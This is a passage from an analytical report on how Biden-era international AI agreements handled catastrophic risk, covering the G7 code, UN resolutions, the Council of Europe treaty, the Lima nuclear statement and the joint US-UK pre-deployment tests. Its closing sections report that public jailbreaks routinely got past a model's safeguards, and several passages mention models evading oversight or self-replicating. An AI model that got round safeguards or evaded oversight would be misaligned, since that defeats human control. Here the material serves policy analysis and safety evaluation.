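The preamble lists the risks of badly designed or malicious AI. Such AI could slow progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals for 2030 on matters such as poverty and health. It could also widen the digital divide between rich and poor countries, reinforce inequality and bias, lead to discrimination, undermine "information integrity" and violate human rights, including privacy. The list ends with a greater risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". That phrase could cover a biological attack, but it could also cover online fraud, so the answer to the first of the five questions, whether the clause names a catastrophic risk,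 is no.

The definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is similarly broad. It describes such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and privacy, "sustainable development oriented" and responsible. It does not specifically mention weapons or keeping a system under human direction.

The strongest verb in the 13 operative paragraphs, where the Assembly states what it decides or asks, is "resolves". The Assembly uses it twice, first to bridge digital divides and then to promote trustworthy AI to support the development goals. Elsewhere it mostly encourages, calls upon, recognizes and acknowledges. Its firmest request, in paragraph 5, calls upon all states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This specifies who should act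 and what they should do, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no request for governments to stop using anything. But it is still a request, and each government judges for itself which risks are undue, with nobody checking what it does.

The resolution addresses testing indirectly. Paragraph 6(b) encourages states to promote trustworthy AI by "encouraging effective measures" to evaluate and reduce risks before deployment, so a state can comply by encouraging others to take those measures. Paragraph 6(n) favours sharing information in order to "identify, understand and act", which is close to the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, and contains the text's only reference to "advanced" AI systems. Paragraph 6(k) endorses human oversight, and its examples are reviews of automated decisions and redress for people harmed by them, such as someone wrongly refused a loan. When the Seoul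 ministers referred to human oversight two months later, they were concerned with models that could evade it altogether.

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules. The resolution also starts no process for drafting a binding agreement and proposes no form of international governance.

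American officials described the risks more broadly than the resolution did. According to the same note, Harris said when it was adopted that governments must address everything from "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to bias, the range she had set out in London. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, who spoke of "existential, universal challenges" when she introduced the text and gave the example of deepfakes in political debates.

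### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 countries had named specific weapons five months earlier, in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued on 30 October 2023. The code sets out 11 actions for developers. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system, using internal and independent external tests, especially before release.

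The code then lists the risks that developers should consider. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "including for non-state actors", and offensive cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The list also covers interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", along with bias, privacy and disinformation. The code is more specific about weapons than the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States joined two days later. It also named self-replication almost seven months before the Seoul ministers did.

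The commitment attached to this list is weak. "Organizations commit to devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate", and a company could devote attention to biological weapons without changing anything about its model. Governments wrote the code for companies as "voluntary guidance" that organizations "may endorse", so the commitment applies only to companies that adopt it. The United States did not take on the commitment by issuing the text.

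Another passage in the code reads almost like a prohibition: organizations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this would bar companies from releasing a model that could help a terrorist group. But the code sets no threshold for "substantial", and each company decides whether its own model's risks are that serious.

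Biden and the other G7 leaders endorsed the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), saying they "welcome" it and calling on developers to commit to applying it. They were firmer with their own ministers, whom they instructed to speed up work towards a wider policy framework "by the end of this year". The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December, within the deadline, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The framework was another document, and it included the code.

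The code contains one promise by the governments themselves, who "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools to help organizations "stay accountable" for carrying out the code. This passes the test for a commitment, although it has no deadline and requires proposals rather than a working system. It is firmer than the plan on thresholds in paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

### Who monitors the code

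The governments kept this promise through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that the group, under Italy's presidency, called on the OECD to develop ways to monitor voluntary use of the code. After a pilot, the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Biden left office. Participating companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that reported in the first round.

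The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, didn't mention the most serious dangers in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and self-replication. Its questions covered how companies classify risks, test models, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and share information about incidents, as well as watermarking, digital literacy and the Sustainable Development Goals. A company could describe its work on those dangers under the general questions, but it could also answer every question without mentioning them.

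The second version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched on 28 May 2026, is more direct. It first asks how an organisation defines risks. One answer the organisation can tick is that it sets stronger safety measures for specific thresholds of dangerous capability, with weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy as the examples. It then asks how the organisation decides when a severe risk would be "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated, and cites the promises that companies made at Seoul. It also asks whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part in the organisation's evaluations. Monitoring of the G7 code thus came to cover catastrophic risk explicitly more than a year after the Biden administration ended.

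According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation submitting a form is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for inaccurate information or for conduct that contradicts its report, but it would have to learn of the problem from another source. Journalists and rival companies can still use a published report to hold a developer to what it reported.

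Participation has been modest. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 20 reporting organisations by June 2025 and 25 by 1 May 2026. It also reported that, when the new version was launched, 57 organisations promised to use it. The OECD's (2026) launch list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. The OECD designed the new version partly to attract smaller organisations, so the total could rise without more frontier developers reporting.

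### The Council of Europe treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the only treaty among the Biden-era AI texts. Representatives of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, drafted it over two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the other first signatories as the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel and six smaller European countries.

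The treaty's aim, under Article 1, is to make activities throughout the life of an AI system fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties take the form "each Party shall". Under Article 16, governments must adopt or maintain measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to those three values. Where appropriate, these measures must require tests before a system's first use. Governments must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

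On paper, Article 16 is stronger than anything in the summit texts. A mass killing with an engineered pathogen would be an attack on the right to life, so a government could cite the article to support regulating frontier AI. But the treaty does not mention any weapon or form of loss of control, and it sets no level of capability at which a government must act. The words "adopt or maintain" also allow a country to count measures it already has. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the treaty is high on obligation and low on precision, like the 1985 ozone convention.

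Article 3 narrows the treaty further with three exclusions:

- A government need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It could use this exemption for its own work on cyber defence or weapons. The exemption is harder to stretch to a company's commercial chatbot.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
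- The treaty does not generally apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters for frontier AI because a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it.

The treaty's effect on frontier developers also depends on a choice left to each country. Governments must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. They must address the risks from other companies too, but can do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* records that Norway declared it would apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, while Ukraine declared it would take other measures.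 Private companies build nearly all American frontier models, so a US government that chose other measures would have had wide discretion over the systems that matter most for catastrophic risk.

The United States never had to carry out these duties. Signing a treaty generally obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification, but does not bind it to the main duties. US ratification would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and there is no sign that any president has asked for it.

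Other governments have also moved slowly. The treaty enters into force about three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The database also shows that countries have kept signing, including Canada and Japan in February 2025 and Albania in June 2026. A more precise protocol could in principle follow, as one did for ozone, and some of the countries best placed to write it have signed the treaty.

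### The Global Digital Compact and the OECD principles

Two broader texts add little on catastrophic risk. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Resolution 78/265 had anticipated, as part of a wider Pact for the Future. They committed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both commitments are specific enough to check, but they are only to study and discuss AI. The OECD's AI principles date from 2019, and its member countries updated them in May 2024. They come closer to addressing control because they call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that may cause undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. However, they are only a recommendation, and "undue harm" covers a biased hiring program as well as a model that evades its operators.

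### Breadth, legal force and content

These differences may exist because governments say less about catastrophic risk when more countries have to agree or when the text will be legally binding. Each extra government can object to a sentence, and officials are more careful with wording that creates legal duties. The table lists the main texts in order of the number of countries involved.

| Text | Countries involved | Legally binding? | Catastrophic risks named |
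|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | 7, with the EU | No | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; self-replication |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 and the EU | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 and the EU | No | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of oversight; autonomous replication |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | No | "Catastrophic" harm, with cybersecurity, biotechnology and control |
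| Council of Europe convention | 57 and the EU took part in drafting | Yes, for countries that ratify, once in force | None |
| General Assembly resolution | 193 UN members | No | None |

Having more signatories may make specific language harder to agree, but the number alone does not predict what governments will accept. The top and bottom of the table fit that explanation, but the middle does not. The Seoul ministers' statement named weapons, while the leaders' declaration of the day before, which had far fewer parties, named none. The Bletchley Declaration used the word "catastrophic" even though China agreed to it alongside America's allies.

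There is even less evidence on legal force, because only one of the texts is a treaty. The Council of Europe would probably have written about human rights in a voluntary declaration too, given its remit. Agreements outside AI, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, also show that binding law can deal precisely with weapons of mass harm. Nearly every country has joined that convention, and the Seoul ministers cited it.

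The risks each text names reflect the purpose for which it was negotiated. Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier AI, and the resulting text names frontier risks. The Council of Europe began with human rights, and the General Assembly resolution was explicitly about sustainable development. The texts also differ in who has to act. The G7 code has the longest list of weapons and asks companies to address the risks, while the Council of Europe treaty places legal duties on governments and lists no weapons. The six texts suggest that governments described the worst dangers most precisely when others had to address them, but six are too few to establish a rule.

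### Why the UN text is about development

One defense of the US approach at the UN is that no other framing would have won over the whole General Assembly. Most UN members have no frontier developer, and many were more worried about being left without AI than about its most extreme dangers. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States had engaged with more than 120 other countries to write the text, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. In July 2024, the Assembly adopted a second AI resolution without a vote, according to the American Society of International Law's note. China sponsored this resolution, which was about helping developing countries build their capacity in AI, and the United States supported it, so rival powers could evidently agree on development.

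This defence explains why the resolution covers development at such length, but not why it includes nothing specific about biological weapons. Brazil and China had both accepted the Bletchley Declaration's language on catastrophic harm in November 2023, and Brazil co-sponsored the American draft four months later. A sentence based on the Declaration would therefore have started with support from two of the largest developing countries. The United States also did not need unanimity, because the Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. A vote would have meant losing the symbolic value of consensus, which Thomas-Greenfield stressed when she said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice".

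There is also evidence that the Biden administration wanted this framing for its own reasons. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from the executive order on AI that Biden had signed the previous October. That order's reporting rule for developers already gave American negotiators a more concrete model to draw on. Harris praised the resolution for offering every country a way to share in AI's benefits, and said past technological revolutions had too often failed to do so. She presented development as an aim of American policy and did not suggest that it was a concession to win other countries' votes.

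The administration most likely divided the subject between forums. It accepted specific language about weapons in the G7 and at the summits, and went to the General Assembly for the widest agreement on general principles. That was a reasonable way to build support, but the resolution that resulted said less about catastrophic risk than the texts backed by fewer countries. Earlier drafts of the resolution would show whether the United States proposed stronger language and dropped it in negotiations, or never proposed it.

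## What was agreed on nuclear weapons and military AI

The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 covered only civilian AI. The United States dealt with military AI in separate texts. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement came closer than any summit declaration to setting a limit on a catastrophic act. US policy already required human control in broader terms, so the main gain for the United States was China's agreement.

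### The Lima statement

The U.S. and Chinese governments published consistent accounts of what their leaders agreed at the meeting, although China's first account was less complete. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The same paragraph records their agreement on the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has nearly the same sentence on nuclear weapons, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but omits the points about AI risk and military AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry issued a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents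 in Lima* (2024), which includes both points and uses "affirmed".

Neither government defined "human control". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains two possible meanings. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A human is "on the loop" if the system can act by itself but an operator can stop it. A government could call either arrangement human control, although the second is much riskier when there are only minutes to react.

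The word "decision" in the Lima sentence is also narrow. It covers a leader's choice to launch, but not the earlier steps of detecting an attack and judging whether the warning is real, or the later steps of transmitting the order and carrying it out. If AI software mistook a satellite for a missile and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

The two governments did not agree to any verification. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base and count missiles, but software inside a nuclear command system is much harder to inspect, and governments keep it secret. The accounts of the meeting do not mention inspections, reports or a follow-up meeting on the subject.

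Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made modest claims for the agreement that day. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he told reporters (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He thought the longer-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in this area. He did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, also found it unclear whether the statement would lead to anything more. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed guidelines on AI in nuclear operations and no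 active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle, though Washington and Beijing announced a broader AI dialogue that September.

### The Geneva talks and the road to Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risk a year earlier, in Woodside, California. This led to the first US–China government talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese officials came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The statement lists no defence officials from either side.

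The governments exchanged views at the talks, which they then described in separate summaries. The Americans raised concerns about "the misuse of AI", including by China, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Chinese officials objected to US "restrictions and pressure" on AI, The Hindu's *U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China in first dialogue* reported.

In the same month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, also publicly invited China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. He said that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to this, as had Britain and France (The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*). In September, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over all critical actions concerning nuclear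 use. The United States endorsed it, but China did not, Fortune (2024) reported.

Two months later Xi agreed to the Lima sentence. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did. The difference in wording may partly explain the change, because the Seoul clause covered every critical action and the Lima sentence covered only the decision. But China may have objected to something else in the Blueprint, which dealt with much more than nuclear weapons. It is also unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed. Both governments called the AI dialogue "candid and constructive" in their accounts of Lima, but neither credited it with the nuclear sentence.

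### The Political Declaration and its missing nuclear clause

The United States had already put a broad nuclear clause into one of its own proposals and then removed it. The clause appeared in the first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published at a conference in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes the clause, which said that states "should maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Those actions would have included the warning before a decision and the launch after it.

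The version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 contains ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, confirms that the drafters removed the nuclear provisions and urges the United States to seek agreement on them. It gives no reason for the removal, and the US government does not appear to have explained it publicly. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes through the final text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the removed provisions, although Steene was a Pentagon official who had helped develop the Declaration.

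The most plausible explanation, though it is an inference, is that Washington wanted more signatures. No other country had publicly joined the February version, according to CNAS, but more than 50 joined the revised one. Most of these countries have no nuclear weapons, and some may have been reluctant to endorse rules for using them. Britain and France probably did not object to the principle, because they had made the same commitment jointly with the United States in 2022.

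The drafters also loosened the measure on deactivating military AI. In February, states were to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. By November, the drafters had made deactivation an example of an "appropriate" safeguard, and they had cut a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

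Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries, not including China, had joined the United States by 13 November. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives a total of 54 by March 2024, when the endorsing states met in the United States and planned three working groups.

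Endorsing states voluntarily committed to implementing the ten measures, making that commitment public, releasing "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures, and continuing discussions with one another. The measures are loosely worded. States should take "appropriate steps", such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful, and should minimise unintended bias. The measures apply to military AI of every kind, from weapons to payroll software, and each government judges its own compliance.

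The Declaration required little new of the United States. CNAS describes the February draft as essentially restating existing American policy documents. For example, the final text calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems, but a Pentagon directive already required senior reviews of most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. With the nuclear clause removed, the Declaration names no catastrophic risk.

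### How concrete the Lima statement was

The best argument for the Lima statement is that it set a specific limit, that a human must decide any use of nuclear weapons by the United States or China. An outsider can therefore describe a clear breach, such as a system that launches missiles without any human order, which is not possible with the Bletchley Declaration. Paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement had a date, but it called only for a set of proposals.

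The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain" control, but neither said that his government "will" maintain it, so the statement is strictly an endorsement. It is still reasonable to infer a promise, because only the two governments could keep control of their own arsenals. However, the United States had already used firmer and broader language without China, as the table shows.

| Text | Position of the US and China | Strength of wording | What humans should control |
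|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper with Britain and France, August 2022 | US a co-author; China not a party | A commitment to maintain control | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | US the author; China not a party | States "should maintain" control | The same |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | US endorsed; China did not | No nuclear clause | Nothing specified on nuclear weapons |
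| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | US endorsed; China did not | "Especially crucial" to maintain control | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Both agreed | "Affirmed the need to maintain" control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | US voted against; China abstained | "Demands" that control is maintained | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

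The objection that the Lima sentence restated existing policy is therefore correct, and the sentence required no change from the United States. Besides the 2022 joint paper, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

The Lima agreement did not add to what the United States had already committed itself to do, though a defender could argue that its purpose was to get China to accept the same limit. It was a real diplomatic gain, because American officials were still asking China for such a statement before Lima, and afterwards they had one from Xi himself.

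The other objection is that the Lima statement concerned military command systems and had little to do with frontier AI. Nuclear war is a catastrophic risk, so the statement belongs in this record. But its limit would apply equally to a crude automatic trigger built with 1970s electronics. It would not affect a company that released a model able to help terrorists make a biological weapon, or one that lost control of a model during training. It also contained no testing provisions for developers. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have stayed focused on keeping a human in the loop even as AI capabilities have accelerated.

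The Lima statement set the most concrete limit on a catastrophic act of any AI agreement Biden made with another leader. It added almost nothing to American obligations and did not address the frontier-model risks discussed at the summits.

### The 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command

In late 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against a UN resolution on the same subject, which Mexico had introduced and the General Assembly adopted on 1 December. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Its preamble takes note of the American and Chinese affirmation in Lima and urges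 other countries to make similar declarations.

The General Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted no, as did Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the text.

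The United States gave its reason in a joint statement with Britain and France after the committee vote on 31 October. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It also repeated the three governments' "long-standing commitment" to human control, in the broad wording of 2022.

Some countries that did not oppose the resolution had similar reservations. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement and that nuclear-armed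 states had still "elected to turn their back".

The stated reason seems a weak one for voting against the resolution, because the preamble acknowledges that AI could help verify disarmament. The three governments may also have disliked the resolution's scope. It covers whole command and communications systems, whereas their own formula covers critical actions, and it asks governments to publish policies on a very secret subject. However, they did not give either point as a reason.

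The vote does not contradict the Lima statement. The United States had affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and it repeated a broader version of that principle when explaining its vote. It had not promised to support every resolution on the subject or to publish its procedures. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration said again in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", in a national report for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. But the vote does show that the United States would not help turn the principle into published policies that other countries could examine.

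A separate vote on the same day is better evidence of a change under Trump. The Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with the United States again opposed. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, as Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This time, in its *Explanation of vote*, it rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called attempts to settle AI's future there "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Klare sees the same hostility to UN governance of AI behind the nuclear vote, and it may have played a part. But it cannot fully explain that vote, because Britain and France also opposed the nuclear resolution and were not among the five opponents of the general one.

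## What governments did to carry out the summit agreements

American officials did more on testing than the summit texts required. Between April and December 2024 they signed a partnership with Britain's AI safety institute, obtained early access to models from two leading developers and published the results of two joint tests. They also launched the network of institutes that leaders at the Seoul summit had set as a goal. They made much less visible progress on thresholds, and nothing they set up gave a government the power to stop the release of a model.

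### The partnership with Britain

On 1 April 2024, Raimondo and Donelan signed the memorandum that Raimondo had promised at Bletchley. According to the official summary, the UK Government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do technical research together, explore exchanges of staff, and share information as far as national laws and contracts allow. None of these aims has a defined endpoint. The institutes also intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and an outsider could check whether they did.

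Both governments tied the memorandum to the summit. Donelan told Parliament that it would let the institutes "follow through on commitments made" at Bletchley (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)), and the U.S. Department of Commerce used almost the same words. The two countries had announced their institutes only five months before the memorandum, at the time of the summit. Such a quick formal link between the institutes is hard to explain without the summit, although governments often present work they had already planned as the fulfilment of a pledge.

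The institutes soon began to share results. Before Anthropic released the first version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in June 2024, the UK institute tested a nearly finished version and passed its findings to the US institute. This suggests that Britain had met the milestone it accepted at Bletchley of having an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic on the test, infers that the testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have described deeper access. The lack of a description is weak evidence, but the worry about shallow access is reasonable, because testers who cannot switch off a model's refusals may miss dangerous abilities that users later find.

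### Early access to American models

On 29 August 2024 the US institute, housed in the federal standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set out a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

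OpenAI and Anthropic's agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute were memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. Either company could therefore have withheld a model from the institute without breaking a legal duty. The agreements still went further than the Bletchley statement on testing, in which governments only recognised that they had a role in seeing that outside evaluations took place.

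It is less clear that Bletchley caused these testing agreements. NIST said they built on Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments that companies had made to his administration, and did not mention the summit. The United States might well have tested models without any international text. The summits more clearly influenced the decision to test models jointly with Britain.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, said it had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work on tests, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). But NIST's August announcement covered only two developers, while eight American companies had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing. The two joint tests that followed covered one model from each company that had signed an agreement.

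### What the joint tests measured

The institutes first tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and published the results four weeks after its release. They then tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, and published the results 13 days after its release.

In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes called themselves, explain the procedure:

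1. Staff ran a trial set of tasks and looked by hand for technical faults that might hide the model's abilities.
2. They adjusted the instructions and the software to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tasks.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote up their findings.

For many tasks, the institutes ran the model as an agent, which means it could take actions as well as answer questions. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposed a command. The software then ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

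The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The US institute used 40 public challenges. The UK institute used 47, including 32 that experts had developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that the model had seen them in training. The UK institute graded tasks by the skill they required and defined an "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional experience.

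The scores below come from the institutes' two summaries, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each "best comparison" is the highest score among the other models the institutes tested in the same exercise.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges solved (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
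| Apprentice-level cyber tasks solved (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improvement of machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks completed (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks completed (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes found that o1 performed about as well as existing models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model could. They warned that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. o1's apprentice-level score is also uncertain, because the overview in the technical report on o1 gives it as 46 percent, while the results section and NIST's summary give 36 percent.

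Only the US institute published findings on biology. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on every kind of question except those about reading tables in scientific papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Such tools also improved o1's performance.

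The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the Claude results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. The result with tools deserves attention, because anyone misusing the model could have tools too. But biologists also analyse sequences in ordinary research, and the institutes did not measure whether Claude met the Seoul ministers' criterion for severe risk, which was whether a model could "meaningfully assist" a group in making a weapon. Measuring that would have required comparing what people could achieve with and without the model.

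The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Public jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the US institute's tests, and the UK institute found that it could "routinely" circumvent them. Both noted that other AI systems had the same weakness and that developers might have further protections outside the model.

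The test of o1 had other limits. OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. Most of the British cyber tasks required the skills of a technically minded novice or an apprentice, only two required those of an expert, and none required those of a government's hackers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Solving every task would not have shown whether a model could carry out the most damaging attacks. The UK institute acknowledged that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available.

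Neither technical report has a section on models evading human oversight or replicating themselves, the ministers' examples of loss of control. The software tests are indirectly relevant, because a model that can improve other models could speed up AI development with less human involvement. The joint tests covered cyber risk most directly, biological risk through general research skills, and loss of control hardly at all.

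### Whether the results could have stopped a release

Neither institute published how many days it had with each model. They described their access only as "a limited period" and wrote that more time and resources could have led to firmer conclusions. Time pressure continued after Biden left office. In July 2026, some testers said that companies gave them days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

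The institutes had no power to block either model, and the developer alone decided whether to release it. The institutes set no score at which a developer should hold a model back, and in both technical reports they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

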